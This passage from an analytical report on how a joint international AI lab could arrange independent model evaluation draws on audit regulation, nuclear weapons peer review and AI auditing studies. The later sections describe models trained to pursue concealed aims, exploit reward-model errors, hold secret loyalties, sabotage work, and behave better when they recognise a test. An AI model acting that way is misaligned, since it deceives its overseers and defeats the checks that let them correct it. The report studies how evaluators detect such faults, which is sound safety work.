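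The two governments reached an agreement on 26 August 2022, and the PCAOB tested it before accepting that it worked. The National Law Review reports that PCAOB staff carried out inspections in Hong Kong from September to November. They picked two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese authorities. According to TMTPost, they saw complete audit papers, kept the information they needed and could interview everyone involved in the audits. In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding against China.

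In its *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China and Hong Kong* (2022), the SEC complained that getting access to inspect these firms had taken over 15 years and an act of Congress. The threat of a trading ban probably worked because it was automatic and expensive. US Senate (2025), a letter from senators to the SEC, says the law affected more than 200 Chinese companies. Congress soon cut the number of consecutive years without inspection that would trigger a ban from three to two.

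China may also have kept its most sensitive audit papers from the PCAOB. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave other reasons, such as the cost of staying listed, but once they had left, the PCAOB had no right to inspect the papers from their future audits. In a joint lab, A could similarly move its most sensitive work to a national project that B and C had no right to inspect.

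Gensler, who chaired the SEC at the time, stressed that the decision was about the PCAOB's access to the firms, not the quality of their audits, and said that inspectors had found numerous deficiencies. In the first reports, published in May 2023, inspectors identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. Gensler added that first inspections in other countries had also turned up many problems, but nobody outside China had previously been able to find the faults in these audits. According to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*, the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million that November.

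The arrangement still depends on political goodwill. In February 2026 the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into whether access in China was "robust". Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, describes suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement. In October, four years after the agreement, the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections on the mainland, in Shanghai, and met senior officials in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

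A joint lab's treaty could include a similar automatic penalty. If A withheld records past a deadline, B and C could stop their payments without first holding a vote that A might win. Their evaluators would probably have to accept tighter limits on copying records than the PCAOB's inspectors do, because copies could leak.

### The rules translated for a joint lab

Each of these rules has a rough equivalent for evaluators from B and C.

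| Matter | Rule for auditors | Equivalent for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Random in Gujarat; by an independent audit committee in the US | A lottery among qualified evaluators for each model, with no say for the training team |
| Pay | A flat fee from a central fund, plus a bonus for accuracy | Pay from a fund that all member states must support, plus a bonus for finding planted faults and avoiding false alarms |
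| Other work | No bookkeeping, system design or internal audit for the same client | No work on the data, training or safeguards of a model they will test |
| Rotation | Lead partners leave after five years in the US; firms after ten in the EU | A quarter of the team leaves each year |
| Later jobs | The firm loses the audit if one of its auditors takes a top post at the client within a year | A waiting period before joining the training team or its contractor |
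| Reporting | Directly to the audit committee | Directly to a committee of B and C's council members |
| Checks on the checkers | Inspections by a public board; surprise backchecks of 20 per cent of readings | A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests |
| Secret records | Inspectors choose the files, see them in full and interview staff | The same rights, without permission to copy the weights |

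The rule on later jobs would be the hardest to copy. Accountants are plentiful, and most can find work with someone other than a particular client. Far fewer people can test an advanced AI model, and many of their possible employers build such models. A long waiting period could deter good candidates, so the lab might have to pay evaluators during it. B and C could also guarantee them a post at home afterwards, which would make an offer from A's contractor less tempting.

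## Two nuclear weapons laboratories that review each other's designs

Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California both design nuclear weapons for the US government, and each reviews the other's work. The reviewers have the same expertise as the designers, unlike company auditors and the FAA's engineers, who had to check people who knew far more about the work than they did.

### Why the United States kept two laboratories

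Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The government opened a second design laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) adds that competition was meant to encourage better work and make shared blind spots less likely. (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, oversees the laboratories.) Livermore had to pursue different designs from those at Los Alamos. Its first few failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 they were starting to work. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the non-nuclear parts.

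Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, because an explosive test would show whether a design worked. But they sometimes found serious problems. For example, Los Alamos showed that an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which Livermore had already begun testing, was not feasible.

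The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests. The last, on 23 September 1992, was of a Los Alamos design, according to *Developing the Annual Assessment* (2018) by Terry Wallace, who was director of Los Alamos when he wrote it. The country has not tested since, although President Trump has threatened to resume testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

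Without explosive tests, the laboratories have to judge ageing weapons from old test data, computer simulations and smaller experiments. No simulation is a perfect model of a nuclear weapon, so it helps to have two. The National Academies committee found that Los Alamos and Livermore used different programs and different assumptions about how plutonium behaves. Both laboratories tended to trust results that agreed, and when the results differed, they worked out why and usually learned something about the weapon.

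A joint AI lab can test its model as often as it likes, but no test before release can reproduce everything that millions of users will try. Its evaluators would therefore have to judge from partial evidence how the model would behave in conditions they could not fully test, much as the weapons laboratories had to do with their weapons after 1992.

### How the yearly assessment works

In 1995 President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, and Congress made the assessment a legal requirement in 2002. The head of each laboratory must assess the weapons that the laboratory is responsible for and say whether any problem makes an explosive test necessary. The law was long known as 50 U.S.C. 2525, but CustomsMobile, which reproduces the US legal code, now lists it as section 6117 of Title 10.

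To help check these assessments, every laboratory must have a red team, which here means experts who challenge an argument rather than people who attack an AI model. The law also lets teams from one design laboratory independently evaluate the other's weapons.

| | Red team | Team from the other design laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Status in law | Compulsory | Optional |
| Members | Experts from all three laboratories, some of them retired | Experts from the laboratory not responsible for the weapon |
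| Method | Reads drafts, questions staff and challenges the conclusions | Runs its own calculations and experiments |
| Reports to | Director of the laboratory under review | Director of the laboratory under review |

According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), red team members could interview staff without telling managers first, but they had no separate budget and could not run experiments or collect their own data. A red team might therefore notice a doubtful assumption but be unable to test it.

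The other laboratory's team can do that work because it gets much deeper access. The current law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, entitles it to all data from underground tests and routine inspections of stockpiled weapons. This is a valuable right. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes a classified library of tens of millions of records, many of which exist nowhere else. For an AI model, the equivalent would be white-box and development access, including the records of earlier models.

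*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how Livermore reviews Los Alamos's weapons. Four Livermore teams each assess one type of Los Alamos weapon. They give preliminary findings to Los Alamos's technical staff in April, then brief a deputy director in July and the director in August. The director signs a letter with the laboratory's conclusions by the end of September, though Livermore's written reports do not arrive until December.

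The director's letter then goes to the government under rules that make it hard for politicians to suppress an unfavourable verdict. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense can add comments, but they must pass the letter unchanged to the President, who must forward it to Congress by 15 March. If the President does not, the laboratory directors must brief the congressional defence committees themselves.

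The reviewers' findings are less protected, because the director whose laboratory they reviewed writes the summary that goes into the letter. The director also chooses which issues the other laboratory's team will examine. A joint lab should not copy this arrangement. If A's chief scientist could choose the questions for B's evaluators and summarise their answers, B's government might never learn what its evaluators were worried about. Every member state should receive the evaluators' full report.

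The military, which would have to use the weapons, gets separate advice. A panel of mostly retired laboratory and military experts holds a conference on the whole stockpile each year and tells the responsible commander where it disagrees with the laboratories. Hospitals and ministries that planned to use a joint lab's model could hire a similar panel.

The whole cycle took about 14 months when GAO studied it, and an AI lab might well replace a model in that time. Officials said they would report an urgent problem immediately, without waiting for the yearly assessment. AI evaluators would need the same right, and would probably use it more often.

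### Where review was strong and where it was weak

The 2015 National Academies committee judged the laboratories' reviews "healthy and robust". Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews of weapons work a year, roughly half of them entirely internal. The committee looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear cases. That is only mildly reassuring, because a fault that both laboratories missed could stay hidden without explosive tests.

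Reviews had also rarely led to a major change of course. The committee thought this was partly because the designers usually got things right. It also suggested that the greatest benefit might come from preparing for a review, when designers recheck their calculations and catch their own mistakes. The Air Force had said something similar about software developers who knew that a capable team would check their work. If so, counting the faults in evaluators' reports would underestimate how much the evaluators helped.

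The committee also found some weaknesses. For most reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold one, whom to invite or what to do about the findings. Sandia had good guidance but used too few outside reviewers. It also had no counterpart elsewhere in the country for the non-nuclear parts it designed, so it could not rely on a rival to review them, as the other two labs could for their designs.

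One of Sandia's mistakes is directly relevant to whether evaluators should come from another country. Its in-house reviewers had missed a mathematical error in a safety system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it even though no accident had revealed it, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. This is only one case, and Britain is a close ally whose experts the NNSA's rules allow to join some of these reviews. An American from outside Sandia might also have found the error.

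Competition between the laboratories could cause resentment if the reviews decided who won. In the 2000s both laboratories designed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, intended to be easier to make and maintain. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by officials from the Defense Department and the NNSA. The criticism improved both designs, but the resentment it caused had still not faded in 2015. Congress cancelled the programme before anyone built a prototype.

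The committee recommended that in future the scientists discuss criticisms among themselves before presenting the designs to officials. This conflicts somewhat with the advice of the committee that reviewed the shuttle's software, which wanted developers and their managers to hear the findings at the same time. Early private discussion lets designers correct a reviewer's mistake, but it also lets them talk the reviewer out of a sound objection. A joint lab could give A's staff two weeks to reply, then send the original finding and the reply to every member state.

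The yearly assessments have caused less trouble because no funding depends on them. Current and former directors told the committee that the process worked because neither laboratory won or lost. The remaining rivalry is mostly professional pride, which still gives Livermore's scientists a reason to look hard for a mistake by Los Alamos. But each laboratory knows that the other will soon review its weapons, so they could be tempted to go easy on each other. The committee did not report any leniency, though it would be difficult to detect.

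### Why reviewers should keep designing

The committee was much more worried about design than about review. Since 1992 the laboratories had done design studies but had not taken a new nuclear design as far as a prototype. The committee expected that within about a decade the laboratories would have no scientists or engineers left with hands-on experience of designing or testing a nuclear weapon.

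It argued that Los Alamos and Livermore should keep separate design capabilities, using different methods, so that they could review each other independently. It also argued that people develop judgement by making something and comparing the result with what they expected. A design can look excellent on a screen and be impossible to manufacture. Reviewers without experience of making things can still check the arithmetic, but they may not recognise an assumption that tends to fail in practice.

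The committee therefore proposed a design competition about every five years. A few dozen people at the laboratories would design and build a prototype that would never enter the stockpile, and test it without a nuclear explosion. The committee expected the extra cost to be modest because the laboratories already had research budgets for similar work. It acknowledged that critics might see the prototypes as preparation for a new arms race.

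The argument is plausible, but it rests on expert judgement, and nobody compared reviewers who still designed weapons with reviewers who had stopped. Some of the committee's own examples count against it. Besides the British reviewer at Sandia, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had never worked on weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it.

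Each of these outsiders helped with a fairly narrow problem, but judging a whole weapon takes broader knowledge. In 2001, for example, Livermore took on the refurbishment of a Los Alamos warhead and had to review its design thoroughly before deciding what to change. People who had only read about warheads would probably have struggled to do this well. The evidence supports a core of reviewers who also build, plus some outsiders who have other expertise.

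Designers have had more to do since 2015. The Department of Energy (2025) requested funding for seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. One of Livermore's warheads, due to enter production in the 2033 financial year, will be the first modern one made entirely from new parts, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Science & Technology on a Mission* (2026). This work should reduce the shortage of practical experience, though giving a programme to one laboratory does not produce a rival design for comparison. Officials have remained concerned about skills, and GAO notes that a major review in 2022 called for a plan to revitalise the research facilities and workforce.

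The laboratories still formally review each other's weapons. They did so as part of the 30th annual assessment, completed in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Deterrence* (2026). But their methods may be becoming more alike. In 2015, some observers already worried that staff moving between the laboratories and sharing software would make them less independent. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* describes more recent pressure on Los Alamos to adopt common digital tools. Shared tools save money and make data easier to exchange, but they also make both laboratories more likely to miss the same fault.

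### A second builder in a joint lab

Livermore's reviewers are as skilled as the designers, have deep access and have a rival's motive to find faults. These three advantages are hard to find together, and none of the checkers at NASA, Boeing or Enron had all of them. In the audit formula, the reviewers' skill and access should raise the discovery probability, and their rivalry should raise the reporting probability.

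Access would be the hardest part of this arrangement for a joint lab to reproduce. Los Alamos can open its archive to Livermore because both serve the same government, which also grants their staff security clearances. Evaluators from B would answer to a different government, and A might fear that they would take its methods home. But Los Alamos and Livermore share many assumptions about what a weapon must do and which dangers matter, and a foreign team might be quicker to question such assumptions.

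Keeping two full laboratories is expensive, and few groups of states could afford to train two leading AI models just so that each team could check the other's. B could train smaller models instead. Suppose B trained two models a year, each for one per cent of the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading run in 2027. The cost would be:

2 × 0.01 × $2,800 million = $56 million a year

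Salaries would add to this cost. B's staff would choose the data, run the training and add the safeguards themselves, preferably using different software from A's. Like the weapons prototypes, the resulting models would never need to be deployed. The staff would learn how a carelessly designed data filter or a rushed final round of training can damage a model, and would know what to look for in A's logs. They could also plant backdoors in their own models and see which tests found them.

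Working on small models would give evaluators practical experience without requiring them to judge their own work, which the dual appointments suggested by Ho and colleagues might require. But some abilities and faults may appear only in much larger models, and running thousands of chips together causes problems that don't arise in small projects. So B's evaluators would still need time with A's staff and access to the full-sized model.

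A could reasonably object that B might use what it learned to start a national AI project, and that outsiders might see the extra training as part of a race, much as critics feared that new warhead prototypes would encourage an arms race. The member states could limit the size of B's models and let A's staff inspect them. They should also keep the evaluation separate from any decision about who trains the next shared model, because A would have good reason to doubt B's verdict if B could win that job by failing A's model.

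## A controlled test of how much access evaluators need

Livermore's reviewers have both the designers' data and a rival's motive to look for mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much each helps. AI researchers can study access more directly by training a fault into a model, giving several teams different amounts of access and seeing who finds it. This is called an auditing game. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known one at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

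### Four teams and one hidden aim

In later rounds of training, developers often use a second AI system, called a reward model, to score a model's answers. Reward models make mistakes, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit such mistakes and not to disclose that it did so.

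*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired its aim. Its training data included documents about an invented academic paper, attributed to Oxford, that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

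To win the game, a team had to find the single aim behind dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Anyone might notice one of these behaviors, but a training team that saw only the behaviors might correct them one at a time and leave the aim in place.

Four teams had up to three days to find the model's aim. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. The successful teams searched the training data, used unusual prompts to get the model to reveal more, and studied its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into simpler patterns that people can label.

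### How much four teams can prove

The black-box team's failure suggests that foreign evaluators with only chat access would struggle to find a fault of this kind, however willing they were to report it. If the team had done as well as the others, A could keep its weights and training data private with little loss of safety.

But with only four teams, luck could easily explain the result. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. If there were three teams on each side and three were going to fail anyway, the chance that they would be the three black-box teams would be one in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three teams from six. Even then, one side might have better investigators.

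The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which they needed. A joint lab would want to know, because A might agree to share one but not the other.

Repeating the game with people is difficult because, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, auditors who have learned the answer can't play again, and there are too few experts to recruit enough teams for statistically reliable results. The game also measured only the discovery probability, because the teams won by reporting what they found and no team member's government or employer would have preferred them to keep quiet.

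### Replacing the teams with AI agents

AI agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the model to an agent that could talk to it, study its internal activity and search its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 to see whether an agent could succeed without the training data.

They had developed a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model describes a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

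Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of faults in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and tried 13 sets of tools on them, 16 times per model.

| Test | What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim, 2025 | Conversation, internal activity and training data | 13% alone; 42% after pooling many agents' findings |
| Hidden aim, 2026 | Conversation and older tools for studying internal activity | Under 3% |
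| Hidden aim, 2026 | Conversation and written descriptions of internal activity | 12–15% |
| AuditBench | Conversation only | About 37% |
| AuditBench | Conversation and the best black-box tools | Over 50% |
| AuditBench, one group of models | Conversation and white-box tools | 46.9%, against 40.2% with conversation only |

These rates are comparable only within each test, because the agents, tasks and scoring differed. In AuditBench, for example, an agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

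The agents in the 2025 test relied heavily on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents.

In a typical success with written descriptions of the model's internal activity, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and then found that the description mentioned known reward-model biases. The weights alone can therefore be enough to find a hidden aim, though in this test the agent succeeded with them only about one time in seven.

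More training data did not always help. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the problem, but the invented documents were in the first. B's evaluators could make the same mistake if A gave them its whole archive. If the fault was an honest mistake, someone from A's training team could help by telling them where to look, but a person who had planted the fault could misdirect them.

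The 2026 results also allow a rough comparison of access with independence. Suppose A's own staff can use the new tool and find a hidden aim 15 per cent of the time, while B's evaluators have only black-box access, find it 3 per cent of the time and always report it. A's staff would bring more faults to light as long as their reporting probability was above:

0.03 ÷ 0.15 = 0.2

A's staff could report just over one in five of the faults they found and still do better than B's evaluators, who reported every fault they found. Even the factory-paid auditors in Gujarat disclosed more than that, about 35 per cent of violations. The 0.2 threshold comes from one artificial model and shouldn't be taken as general, but it shows how much of the benefit of independence a joint lab could lose by withholding access.

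Adding more agents helped less than might be expected. If each has a 13 per cent chance of success and they work independently, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is:

1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43

This is about what the researchers achieved by pooling many agents. Some agents had probably found the aim without their answers being identified as correct in the pooled investigation. A joint lab that collected reports from several teams would also need someone who could pick the correct explanation from among the plausible ones.

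### When black-box tools do better

AuditBench's best tools needed only black-box access, which seems at first to contradict the human game. These tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the replies. One hidden behaviour was to give glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. To find it, the agent had the model being tested write messages that a user might send. In some of these, the user began by saying they worked at Anthropic, and the model's tone changed when the agent sent them back.

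White-box tools did much better on some other behaviours. In one group of models, the best white-box tool let agents detect a hidden bias against AI regulation 88 per cent of the time, while agents limited to conversation never found it. In another group, *AuditBench* found white-box tools made almost no difference on average. This variation is another reason to give two teams different methods.

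Different criteria for success help reconcile the two results. AuditBench asked agents to identify a behaviour, which they might see in a reply if they found the right prompt. The human teams had to explain why a model behaved as it did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they noticed.

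The hidden behaviours in AuditBench included secret geopolitical loyalties, the fault that founders of a joint lab might fear most. These loyalties often did not appear in ordinary conversation. Deliberately planted behaviour can go undetected in ordinary testing, so B and C should not be very reassured if chatting with the model reveals no problems.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained each model. Averaged across tools, agents identified 51.3 per cent of hidden behaviours in the easiest group and 22.2 per cent in the hardest. A joint lab that uses planted faults to measure its evaluators' skill should plant them in several ways, because a single easy method would make the evaluators look better than they are.

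Human judgment can still add to automated testing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who also judges models in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours and classified all five models correctly.

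The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost when it averaged its results across thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. It also included two harmless models, which let researchers check for false alarms. Bowman put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50 per cent, though both behaved oddly enough that real auditors would have investigated further.

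### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every check and then behave differently in a hospital. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes that it might be in a test. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this rate rose from 1–2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. Reducing the awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, so the original tests had made the models look safer than they were.

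Models do not always write such suspicions down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. The model never mentioned a test, but descriptions of its internal activity showed signs that it was aware of being tested 16 per cent of the time. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular set of coding problems and under 1 per cent in real conversations with users.

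Nobody can check these figures against what the model really represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test questions to look more like real requests. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same. They treat the figures as a way to compare tests, and warn against reading 20 per cent as the true share of cases where the model recognises a test.

More realistic tests would help, and evaluators from B and C could base them on requests from their own ministries and hospitals. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs misbehaved mostly in work that resembled Anthropic's own, and the researchers expected that it would be hard to distinguish them from harmless models without realistic examples of that work. B may not want A's engineers to see how its defence ministry uses the model, so B's evaluators could run those tests themselves and share only the failures, with the sensitive details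 removed.

### Why testing the final version is too late

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, gives three reasons for testing more than the last checkpoint. One is evaluation awareness. Apollo also argues that some of the worst dangers arise while developers use a model internally, often long before release, when a badly behaved model might run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor.

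Apollo's other reason is that risk depends partly on how a company handles its models. Even with a full copy of the weights, evaluators would need to see the company at work to learn whether it monitors every internal use and what its staff do after a warning.

Apollo cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

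A less serious fault in Claude Opus 4.6 shows what earlier access can add. Some early checkpoints occasionally answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the users as non-native English speakers. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Evaluators who had only the final weights might never have seen the fault, and without the training data they could not have confirmed its cause.

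In a proposal for outside reviews of training runs, Apollo Research accepts that developers understand their own runs far better than outsiders feasibly could. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, takes different skills from building models, and that an outside organisation could develop those skills by working with many developers. Apollo sells evaluations, so it benefits if companies give outside evaluators a larger role.

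That argument is weaker for evaluators who work only for a joint lab, because they would see few training runs. They could get some practice on the small models B trained for itself, or spend time with an organisation that tests other companies' models.

Apollo also suggests that outside reviewers could examine sensitive records and publish only their conclusion. In a joint lab, B's evaluators could inspect A's training logs on A's premises and tell their government whether the model was safe, without revealing A's methods. B's government would have to trust its evaluators' judgement without seeing all the evidence, which may be easier if it appointed them.

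### When white-box tools mislead

Even with deeper access, evaluators may miss a fault because the tools for using that access are still imperfect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team studying models' internal activity has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

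Lindsey also gives a reason to keep improving white-box tools, which still make mistakes but are becoming more necessary. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so evaluators may learn less from a model's written answers and reasoning than they used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps.

The written descriptions of internal activity can be wrong, and they sometimes mention phrases that do not appear in the conversation. An evaluator can catch such a mistake by reading the conversation, but can't easily check a claim about the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across several descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

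A good reconstruction score does not prove that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small open model by starting the tool's training with implausible statements. The resulting tool reconstructed the internal activity almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. If A supplied such a tool with a high score, B's evaluators would still need to test it on models with faults they already knew about.

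Evaluators also have to know how to use what a tool gives them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed good evidence of a hidden behaviour, yet agents with those tools did no better. Some agents tried a useful tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. Others followed false leads, or saw the behaviour and dismissed it as unimportant. Human evaluators may make fewer of these mistakes, but a government that gained access to the weights could easily learn less than it hoped if it sent people who had never worked with them.

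False leads would be particularly damaging between governments. The tool might produce a false description suggesting to an evaluator from B that the model favours A. The evaluators should find support for the claim in the model's behaviour or training data before B's government accuses A of planting a secret loyalty. B therefore needs access to the training data partly to avoid making a false accusation.

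## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators usually have to work inside the developer's company if they need training data, early checkpoints and conversations with the people who built a model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders do this. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has worked inside both. The companies admit evaluators voluntarily, so they might refuse to readmit one who annoys them.

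### A trial at four companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to judge the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and to unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what unpublished information METR could disclose. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the public report that followed, though some earlier agreements had required it.

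METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges the weaknesses of this process. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

Silent exits can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20 companies take part over several years, and four of them have a serious problem. If two of those four leave quietly, the published reports cover 18 companies, two of which have the problem:

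- true share: 4 ÷ 20 = 20 per cent
- share in the published reports: 2 ÷ 18 = 11 per cent

The published findings could all be accurate and still give a wrong overall picture. A joint lab could prevent this by telling all its member states about each evaluation before it starts, so that they would all notice if A cancelled one.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that this was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were therefore removed without any note.

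METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. This was one reason it offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but if an evaluator drops them only when they are unflattering, the report will favour the company even though each omission looks reasonable. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it hid a serious danger. The pressure seems to have affected smaller matters, where an evaluator can most easily give way without noticing.

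### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large project was at Anthropic alone, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. If each model helps build the next one faster, people have less time to find and fix dangerous faults.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the results, puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks:

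2.5 × 11 = 27.5 weeks of work

METR's review took roughly half a year of one person's work. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw staff surveys and performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

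On 15 October, near the end of the project, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied six people with equipment and office space. Anthropic can't veto their publications but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

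Partway through METR's project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, and Anthropic may have had a harmless reason. But IEEE's definition of managerial independence requires evaluators to decide what they examine, and in this case Anthropic made that decision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the use of computing power as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track, with embedded evaluators monitoring the figures.

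One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The precaution was sensible, but the episode shows that this small field already faces the problem, familiar from Enron and Andersen, of evaluators who may later work for the companies they evaluate.

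### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In a public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version of the report, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

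METR based its own estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Method | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
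| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic would have made nearly two years' worth of progress in a year. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to such tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

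METR's main estimate of 1.9 is less than two, so it doesn't contradict what Anthropic told the public. But the interval extends well to either side of two, so the data can't show whether the true value is above or below it. Anthropic's public wording sounded much more certain than the private version.

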